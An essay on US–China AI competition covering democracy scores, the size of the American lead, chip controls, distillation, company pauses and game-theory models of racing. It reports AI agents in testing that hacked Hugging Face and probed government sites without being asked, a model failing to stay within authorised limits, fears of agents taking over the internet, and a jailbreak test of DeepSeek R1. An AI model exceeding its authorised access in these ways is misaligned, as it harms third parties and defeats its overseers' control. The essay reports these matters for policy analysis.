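The United States has itself become less liberal, according to the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, which runs the largest project that measures democracy. Its Liberal Democracy Index combines the judgements of thousands of experts on elections, checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law into a score between 0 and 1. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years.

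V-Dem reported that the United States' democracy score fell by 24% in a single year, and that its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Pew Research Center reported a US score of 0.57 for 2025, down from 0.75, while the other G7 democracies scored between 0.64 and 0.80. Congress's power to constrain the president declined most. By Nord and colleagues' measure, it fell by a third, to its lowest level in over a century.

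V-Dem still classes the United States as an electoral democracy. Its scores for elections did not change, but V-Dem re-rates elections only in years with a national election, and the United States held none in 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), a commentary on a constitutional law site, pointed to a bill that would require documentary proof of citizenship to register to vote as a threat to the electoral part of democracy too.

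Expert ratings are open to challenge. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little democratic decline worldwide, so experts may have become gloomier. V-Dem's steering committee also stressed, alongside its latest data, that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. Neither point accounts for a one-year fall of 0.18 in one country. But China remains among the lowest-scoring countries in the world, so a comparison on liberal grounds still favors the United States by a wide margin.

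Whether a state is becoming more or less liberal matters when a technology could make its government's power permanent. If an American company built the first ASI in 2030, the government might at first use it with restraint. Five years later, a president could ignore the courts, postpone an election and keep control of the system. The liberal lead would then have produced the unrivalled authoritarian superpower it was supposed to prevent.

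If a liberal government has a 1% chance of failing in any given year, it has about a 5% chance of failing within five years and about a 40% chance within 50 years. If the yearly chance is 3%, those figures rise to about 14% and 78%. Countries have usually recovered from such failures. Nord and colleagues estimate that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed. But those recoveries relied on workers who went on strike, officials who defected and soldiers who stopped obeying, and a ruler with AI enforcers might not need any of these people.

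So a liberal leader would have to constrain its future governments while it is still liberal. For instance, it could give courts and legislatures their own control over the most powerful systems, or make sure that allied democracies have comparable AI. The second measure would conflict with American primacy, because an ally can only check the United States if it has nearly equal power. An entente could allow for this, although Nord and colleagues also list Britain and Italy among the countries that have started to become less democratic.

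### If nobody controls the result

All of this assumes that the winner controls its AI. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024), his essay against the entente, argues that the winner probably won't. He expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, and he doubts that research will catch up if they keep scaling quickly. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because both sides lose as soon as either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. It would then matter very little whether the United States or China built the AI, since neither government's values would guide it.

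Tegmark would allow "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that serve specific purposes, as soon as they meet national safety standards. AGI would have to wait until developers could show, with numbers, that it was safe. Regulators already require this for jet engines, whose failure rate, he says, must be below 0.0001% per hour. He thinks Washington and Beijing would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and could then press other countries to follow.

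One reader's reply to the essay suggests why he and Amodei disagree, though both think that loss of control is possible. The reader guesses that Amodei considers lasting authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, much more likely than an AI catastrophe, while many people who worry about AI safety think the reverse. Someone who thinks authoritarianism is more likely will accept a riskier race than someone who thinks catastrophe is.

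The choice between a careless democracy and a careful autocracy depends on how likely each is to lose control of its ASI and on how good an authoritarian future would be. Suppose the democracy has a 30% chance of losing control and the autocracy has a 10% chance. If a liberal future under human control has a value of 1, an authoritarian future under human control has a value of *a*, and a future after loss of control has a value of 0, then the democracy is the better choice when 0.7 > 0.9*a*, or when *a* is below about 0.78. If the democracy's chance of losing control is 60%, *a* must be below about 0.44.

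People who think that life under a permanent AI dictatorship would be nearly worthless will prefer even a very careless democracy to a careful autocracy. People who think that most lives in an authoritarian state are still well worth living, or that dictatorships eventually soften, will prefer the autocracy at a much smaller difference in care. Premise 3 alone can't settle the choice, because it covers only the futures in which somebody stays in control. Whether American laboratories are more careful than Chinese ones is a separate question about their safety practice.

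### People with no vote in either country

Nearly four in five people live in neither the United States nor China. They can't vote out an American president, and American constitutional protections mostly don't cover them. Amodei's limits cover them only in part. He forbids domestic mass surveillance, but his statement to the Pentagon expressly supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, which can include an American agency reading an Indonesian's messages.

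The US government gave foreigners another reason for caution in June 2026, when it briefly suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's strongest models. A foreign hospital or company that depends on such a model has to plan for another suspension, and it can't vote against the government responsible. Because the restriction was based on nationality, customers also couldn't avoid it through good conduct.

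A nurse in Zambia choosing whether the United States or China should lead in AI could judge both by what they have done in her country. American money has paid for much of Zambia's HIV treatment, but the Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025, after an election in which no Zambian could vote. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that employees of the Chinese company Huawei had helped Zambian officials track down opposition bloggers, which Huawei denied.

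She has some reason to choose the liberal leader. When American agencies spy on foreigners, American newspapers sometimes expose it, as they did with Snowden's documents, and foreign governments can then protest. A Chinese lead would make surveillance tools better and probably cheaper. Nord and colleagues cite Zambia as an example of how fragile a return to democracy can be. If she expects her own government to be the main danger to her, the evidence on Chinese exports should matter a lot to her.

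If she is more worried about losing access to medicine and AI when another country's politics change, she may not want either power to be far ahead. Two close competitors would both have to court Zambia. Openly published models, which have come mostly from Chinese companies, would let local programmers run AI that no foreign government could switch off. The American lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic recommends would weaken her government's bargaining position. But two close competitors might also take more risks with safety, and a loss of control over AI in California or Hangzhou would affect Zambia too.

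## Whether a lead can be kept and used for safety

Advocates of a liberal lead answer the danger of losing control of AI with premise 4, that liberal states can stay ahead and that being ahead gives them time to make their systems safe. Researchers have measured the American lead in several ways, and in 2026 the leading American companies had several chances to use some of it for safety.

### How far ahead the United States is

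Most published figures describe how long ago American models had the abilities Chinese models have now, which scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level. A government considering a slowdown would rather know the forward-looking gap, but it can only be forecast because it depends on future chips, talent and the help AI gives to researchers. Both gaps are hard to measure at any given moment because each company releases a model only every few weeks or months. One strong Chinese release can halve the measured gap overnight even if progress inside the laboratories was steady.

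The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and dates each model by its public release. By that measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a gap of six and a half months across dozens of tests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared openly published models with closed ones and cited outside estimates that the open models were four to eight months behind. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so this is a rough guide to the gap between the US and China. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs the models itself and includes unpublished tests, which developers can't train for. When it evaluated DeepSeek's models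 in September 2025, the best American model solved over 20% more software-engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. CAISI's method is harder to game than a comparison of published scores, but its result can't be converted into a lead in months.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap much lower, at two or three months, down from 12 to 14. An estimate is most likely to be that low just after a strong Chinese release. In July 2026, for example, Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, and a speaker on ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* said it had frightened American AI circles after months in which the United States seemed to be pulling away.

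The usual figures for the American lead may also be too low. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu, said the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies keep many of their best models unreleased, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. An analysis that ChinaTalk published in December 2026 makes the same point about Epoch's dates. The analyst adds about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their most capable models internally for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

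A lead of six to nine months therefore seems the best estimate at the end of 2026. Anthropic hopes for 12 to 24 months, which would be about double that or more. It would also be at the limit of what the Washington think tank CSIS considered possible in March 2025, when it called a lead of more than a year or two "unrealistic", according to Lim (2025), *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*.

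### What chip controls do

American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States also makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, mostly because of export controls. Chinese chipmakers can't buy ASML's most advanced machines and can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year contain Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. These bottlenecks help explain a forecast, cited by Anthropic, that Huawei will produce 4% as much aggregate compute as Nvidia in 2026.

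China's position would be far worse without American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies get them in three ways:

- **Buying legally.** They bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year, of a kind meant for gaming and design that falls just under the legal limits.
- **Smuggling.** In one case, smugglers peeled off Nvidia's labels and put on those of an invented brand.
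- **Renting.** This is the largest channel. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and fly home with it.

Controls that leak this much can still work. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run. A company can gather enough chips for one big run and produce an impressive model, but it will struggle to find enough for hundreds of experiments beforehand and millions of users afterwards. In a ChinaTalk interview in February 2025, Amodei said the controls were never going to keep a company like DeepSeek from getting tens of thousands of chips, but could keep it from getting a million.

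Scarce compute also makes it harder for Chinese laboratories to hire. Qian's article on pacing reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian says leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and give researchers less freedom to try new ideas, because experiments use up chips.

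Enforcement seems to make a difference. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its licensing rules to large overseas rentals. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* say Moonshot now expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. One thought Moonshot's next flagship might slip to mid-2027.

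Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, argues that every chip it can't sell there creates a customer for Huawei. Brookings doesn't share Nvidia's commercial interest, but its *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) also concludes that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to push harder for a fully self-reliant supply chain. There are signs of this among Chinese AI companies. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, and Zhipu and DeepSeek are already building systems with Huawei.

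Anthropic replies that Beijing started its largest chip programmes years before the controls, and that these programmes have achieved little in the most difficult parts of the supply chain. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it to protect domestic chipmakers. This supports Anthropic's first point. The Chinese government evidently wants self-sufficiency whether or not American chips are for sale, although a ban makes it easier to persuade Chinese companies to go along.

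The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. Amodei conceded in the 2025 interview that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but thought the years that mattered would be over by 2030 at the latest. If ASI arrives in 2029, a strong Chinese chip industry in 2038 will come too late to matter. But if ASI takes until 2045, the controls will have gained a few years while making China a more capable and independent rival. Paul Triolo, a consultant VOA interviewed for *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs close to Western performance.

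Controls also invite retaliation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who points out that Beijing can restrict rare earths and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. Controls that caused a long shortage of those components would slow the leader too.

### How Chinese developers follow the frontier

China's 16-fold disadvantage in compute should leave it further behind than it is. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated from the past relationship between compute and capability that this disadvantage should produce a gap of about 13 months, and that distillation reduces the gap by about six and a half months.

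The arithmetic behind this is useful for judging a slowdown. Capability grows with multiples of compute, so each doubling adds about the same amount of progress. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out to 3.25 months per doubling. Distillation recovers six and a half months, or two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours likens it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

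ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where riding behind the leader reduces wind resistance. Distillation is one form. Chinese companies also copy efficiency gains that American companies have proved, wait a few months to buy training data and practice environments at a fraction of their original price, read published research, and sometimes steal secrets. ChinaTalk's analyst concludes that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American advances.

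DeepSeek's work on efficiency has been influential. But finding more efficient methods takes experiments, and experiments take compute, so there is little reason to expect Chinese developers to find them faster than American ones, even if having fewer chips gives them more reason to look. Any methods they publish also help the Americans.

American companies report distillation on a large scale. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns, with about 151 million of those exchanges coming from Alibaba. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture. No outsider has access to the evidence needed to settle this, and IFP had to rely on a few experiments, so the figure of six and a half months could be substantially wrong.

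American companies have started to close this channel by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect accounts that harvest it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this cut the harvested data by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release, and one of The Business Times's sources partly blamed the safeguards.

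The safeguards have gaps, though. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. When a model writes software, its file edits and commands stay visible even if its reasoning is hidden, and a Chinese developer can run the code to check that it works. Moonshot has reportedly switched to distilling from Google's and Meta's models, so one careless American company may be enough to let distillation continue.

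Chip controls and safeguards against distillation also work at different speeds. Chan told VOA that blocking distillation hurts sooner because it affects post-training, when developers refine a finished model for particular tasks. Losing rented compute affects pretraining, the much larger run that gives a new flagship model its basic abilities. Together, the two measures could lengthen the American lead considerably in 2027, but most of the evidence so far is reports of delays from unnamed people.

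### Whether companies slow down when they are ahead

A lead helps with safety only if someone uses it for safety. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei suggested using about a quarter of a two-year lead to make American systems safe. He thought that if the United States and China were level, Americans who opposed safety laws because China would jump ahead would be "absolutely correct".

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This supports the claim that close competition weakens safety commitments, since competition led a company with an unusually strong interest in safety to give one up.

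But a wide national lead over China does not reduce the competitive pressure between American companies. In November Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his proposals on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. Anthropic could be two years ahead of DeepSeek and still have OpenAI and Google just behind it.

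The pauses of 2026 began after an accident in July, when a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training again in September, after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

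OpenAI stopped because something had gone wrong, within weeks of Kimi K3 making the lead over China look smaller. It does not seem to have stopped because it had a lead to use. Serious accidents may be a stronger reason to slow down than a comfortable lead is.

Anthropic's conduct in the autumn comes closer to premise 4. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match its developers' intentions). It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. In 2025 he had proposed giving up a quarter of a lead. Six weeks is close to that, at about a fifth of a six-and-a-half-month lead.

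The United States as a whole gave up much less of its lead than that. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to wait. Anthropic gave up some of its position among American companies, but the American frontier kept moving. Only a rule that binds all American companies would use the national lead for safety. Amodei made this point in 2025, when he said that Western companies "can all be brought under the same law".

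Some safety measures hardly use up a lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reviews proposed laws that would make companies publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks. Such tests need staff and some compute, but they cost very little compared with a training run. Even a country with no lead over its rival could afford them, so a close race is a poor reason to skip them.

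### Safety practice in Chinese laboratories

If the United States lost its lead, the effect on safety would depend partly on how careful the Chinese companies are. The best evidence on this comes from sources that don't compete with them.

The Chinese government requires developers to test their models before release. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that companies held models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. The approval process has since become more like registration, but developers still have to run a battery of tests and submit the results. They spend the overwhelming majority of that effort on political and social content. Sheehan thinks the same system could handle AI-enabled cyberattacks smoothly if the Communist Party came to see them as a comparable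 threat.

CAISI, a US government body, tested a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 model with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards. R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI may have an interest in this result because the US government wants the world to buy American AI, but it doesn't sell models, and researchers can download R1 and repeat the test.

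The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit headed by Tegmark that campaigns against building superintelligence, graded eight companies in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Among the Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D−, about as low as the weaker American companies, Meta and xAI, which both got a D.

The best American laboratories seem more careful about dangerous capabilities than any Chinese laboratory, but an American company isn't necessarily careful. OpenAI had one of the highest grades in the index, but its agents attacked Hugging Face seven months later. China also has a working system for checking models before release, which the US government lacks, though so far China has used it mainly for censorship.

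### Amodei's case for slowing down while staying ahead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked American companies to slow down without giving up their lead. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so there was little to learn from studying them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

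His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. Companies would continue training throughout but take the time to make each model safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors.

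The plan also depends on denying China the means to catch up. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", so he asks for tighter chip controls, action against smuggling and an end to unauthorised distillation. In his view, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because if they slowed by more, Chinese projects would overtake them.

Amodei writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But he puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By his own reasoning, then, the present lead is too short to provide the extra time he wants. Either denial would have to lengthen the lead, or China would have to slow down too.

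Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks even the attempt would be self-sabotage. He sees two ways to win, by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open model that everyone else builds on, and he thinks the plan threatens both. China already leads in open models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Rules that require a model's owner to be able to withdraw it if it is dangerous would make it hard for American companies to compete in open models, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. This would weaken American influence abroad, but Leavy's argument about superintelligence holds only if China would keep its present speed without the United States in front.

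Commentators in China read the same essay as an attack on their country. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relayed a Global Times article on the subject. In that article, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua said that no company would slow down and that each wanted the others to do so. Anthropic's later delay counts against the first claim, but Google's releases somewhat support the second.

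American critics doubt that Amodei is the right person to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was doing better than its rivals at the time, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would work. He argues that bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in banks, while evaluators invited in by a company would either earn far less than the employees around them and eventually apply for jobs there, or depend on the industry's money. Amodei's November essay partly answers this by asking for the law to require evaluators, but it leaves open who would pay them.

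Critics who are more worried about safety object that Anthropic has offered so little. It promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future AI during the first 14 days after training. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that critical capabilities are six model generations away, so the waits would total 84 days. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, or 12 to 18 months over six generations. The actual delay would be smaller because researchers could keep using older models while they waited, but it would still be a serious slowdown. Unless it also slowed China, it could exceed the whole American lead.

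### What a slowdown would do to the gap

Leavy and Amodei both assume that China would keep its pace if the United States slowed down. The ChinaTalk analysis tests that assumption for a delay in releasing models and for a cut in American compute.

Suppose that American companies develop models as fast as before but release each one six months later. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that both countries now release models as soon as they finish them, and that China is six and a half months behind. The result depends on how much Chinese progress is lost when there are no fresh American models to learn from:

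| Progress China loses | Gap between the best models in the laboratories | Gap between released models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 3 months | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 6 months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |

The gap between the laboratories doesn't shrink in any of these cases, because American development hasn't slowed. In the worst case for the United States, Chinese products become almost as good as American ones, which nearly closes the commercial gap. If drafting is worth about as much as ChinaTalk thinks, the result should be closer to the bottom row, and the commercial gap would remain too.

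A release delay protects the public from a model that companies haven't finished testing, but it isn't pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the laboratories. A delay wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

Cutting compute would slow development and shrink the lead. By IFP's figures, halving American compute would reduce the advantage from 16-fold to eightfold and the gap from compute alone from 13 months to 9.75. If Chinese companies still closed half of that gap by distillation, the actual gap would fall from 6.5 months to about 4.9. If they still recovered 6.5 months, it would fall to 3.25. Cutting American compute by three-quarters would leave a gap of between zero and 3.25 months. If chip controls halved Chinese compute while the United States halved its own, the ratio would stay at 16 to 1 and the gap wouldn't change. ChinaTalk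 concludes that a compute cut would take away a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

These results depend mainly on how much drafting helps China. If Chinese engineers would have made most of those advances anyway, they would keep going at nearly the same speed without it, and Leavy's fears would be closer to the truth. Theft matters too, because a spy who can copy an unreleased model doesn't have to wait for its release. The gains from the new safeguards and from delaying releases also overlap. If the safeguards have already ended most distillation, the gap will grow towards 13 months without any delay, and delaying releases will take little more away from China.

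The compute estimate also assumes that the relation between chips and progress stays the same. Anthropic expects AI to do more and more of the research, and an advantage in compute to compound as a result. Giving up half of it for a year could then mean losing far more than three months. A slowdown would also become more valuable for safety, because AI doing AI research is the process Amodei most wants to control.

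A country with a secure lead may still not use it for safety. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could risk slowing down, nobody had a clear answer. She expects "get ahead first" to remain an argument against slowing down however large the measured lead, because fear of China drives the demand for a bigger lead more than any benchmark does. If she is right, extending the lead from seven months to 14 would not bring a slowdown unless the government had said beforehand that 14 months was enough.

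## When a state gains by racing and when by pausing

A government that refuses to slow down until it is further ahead relies on premise 5, the claim that an authoritarian state takes the lead if only the liberal side holds back. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test this claim. It also separates the question of whether a state loses by pausing alone from the question of whether it would still want to race a rival that had paused, which people often treat as one question.

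### One race, two games

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing to ASI and pausing. If neither builds it, nothing changes and both score 0. If a state wins the race and controls its ASI, it gains 20 points and its rival loses 20. If it wins but can't control its ASI, both states lose 180. When both race, each is equally likely to win. The scores are invented, but the set-up comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher.

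If the chance of losing control is 5%, a state that races alone can expect 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 180 = 10 points. The same arithmetic gives the other scores, with the American one first in each cell:

| Risk of losing control: 5% | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −28, 10 |
| **US races** | 10, −28 | −9, −9 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. The United States does better by racing whether China pauses (10 instead of 0) or races (−9 instead of −28). China reasons in the same way, so both race and score −9, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both paused. A mutual promise to pause wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

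Now suppose that the risk is 20% and everything else stays the same:

| Risk of losing control: 20% | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −52, −20 |
| **US races** | −20, −52 | −36, −36 |

This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. If China pauses, the United States now does better by pausing too, because even winning the race isn't worth the risk. If China races, the United States still prefers to race. Both states pausing and both states racing are therefore stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, because neither state can do better by changing only its own choice.

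A state that pauses alone gets the worst score in both tables, so both fit premise 5. But only the first table gives a state a reason to race against a rival that would pause.

Which game the two governments are in depends on how likely and how bad they think a loss of control would be. If the gain from winning is *G* and the loss from a disaster is *D*, racing against a paused rival is worthwhile only while the risk is below *G*/(*G* + *D*), which is 10% with the scores above. Hunter Ash, a writer quoted in the post, thinks deterrence can't work for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That is right only for someone who thinks the loss from a disaster would be no greater than the gain from winning. If the loss would be nine times the gain, a 10% risk is enough, and according to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both given estimates at least that high.

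Ash mainly worries that a rival might build ASI in secret and leave everyone else unable to respond. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose, so this worry can't turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how much trust a state needs. At a risk of 20%, the United States does better by pausing if it thinks China is at least 44% likely to pause. That figure would rise to 55% if the penalty for losing the race were 40 points instead of 20. With a penalty of 20 points but a risk of only 12%, just above the switching point, it would be 81%, so a trust dilemma can be almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma.

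In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing imply a trust dilemma. If an ASI could overpower any army, losing control of it would be ruinous for the state that built it, and a race also risks war and a seizure of power at home. They still give an example in which a state would race. The United States is about to build an ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds one, which it considers equally disastrous whether or not China stays in control, so it builds. But if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese ASI to 5%, holding back would become the safer choice.

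If the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing, and the risk is very low, both states prefer a race to a mutual pause. With a gain of 20 and a loss of 10, this happens when the risk is below about 2.7%. Leaders who expect ASI to cure most diseases, whoever builds it, may have this preference, and they wouldn't want an agreement to pause even if they trusted their rival completely.

### How a lead and hostility set the level of safety

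The tables treat racing as all or nothing, but a developer can also choose how careful to be. Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

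A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower has to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can add precautions until these are equal, which happens at *s* = Δ/*e*. If it adds more, the follower would cut its own safety to win.

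With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Doubling the lead would raise the safety level to 0.6 and cut the chance of disaster to 40%, which supports the claim in premise 4 that a lead gives time for safety. But halving the enmity to 0.5 would reduce the risk by the same amount.

The number of teams and what they know also matter. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill counts for more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and an enmity of 1:

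| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because the leading team is more likely to have a close competitor. The leading American companies already have close competitors. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, though mergers would raise the risk of an AI-enabled coup.

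Information can raise the risk because two teams that know they are close also know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. A team without that information can't tell whether cutting corners would help, but if it cuts them and wins, it certainly faces the extra danger.

Both effects have exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if every team's capability is public than if each team knows only its own. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, for instance, the chance of disaster is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private. Extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

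### Races that luck can decide

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, which matters less when the race's decisiveness, *m*, is higher. A state that is 0.2 ahead, after subtracting what it loses by taking precautions, has a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88% chance when *m* is 10.

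More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. The atomic bomb is an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. The government greatly increased its spending, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

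If Amodei is right that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, the winner of the race depends more on effort and less on luck. So his reason for thinking restraint fails is also a reason to expect the race to be dangerous.

Luck also changes the effect of information. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, some discover they are far apart and compete less, while others discover they are close and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In their main example, public information is safer than private information until *m* reaches 6. This qualifies the earlier warning about information, and it means American and Chinese intelligence about each other's laboratories could calm the race or speed it up.

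The paper's historical cases are weaker evidence than its mathematics. Sputnik showed in 1957 that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States, which had not made its own programme a priority, launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The paper presents both as examples of what its model predicts, but South Africa's neighbours could not have built a bomb even if they had known about the weapons.

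In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension more relevant to AI, the loser's experiments can cause one too, so each state controls only part of the danger and the race becomes riskier. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a developer can do harm before anyone has won.

### Restraint while AGI is still some way off

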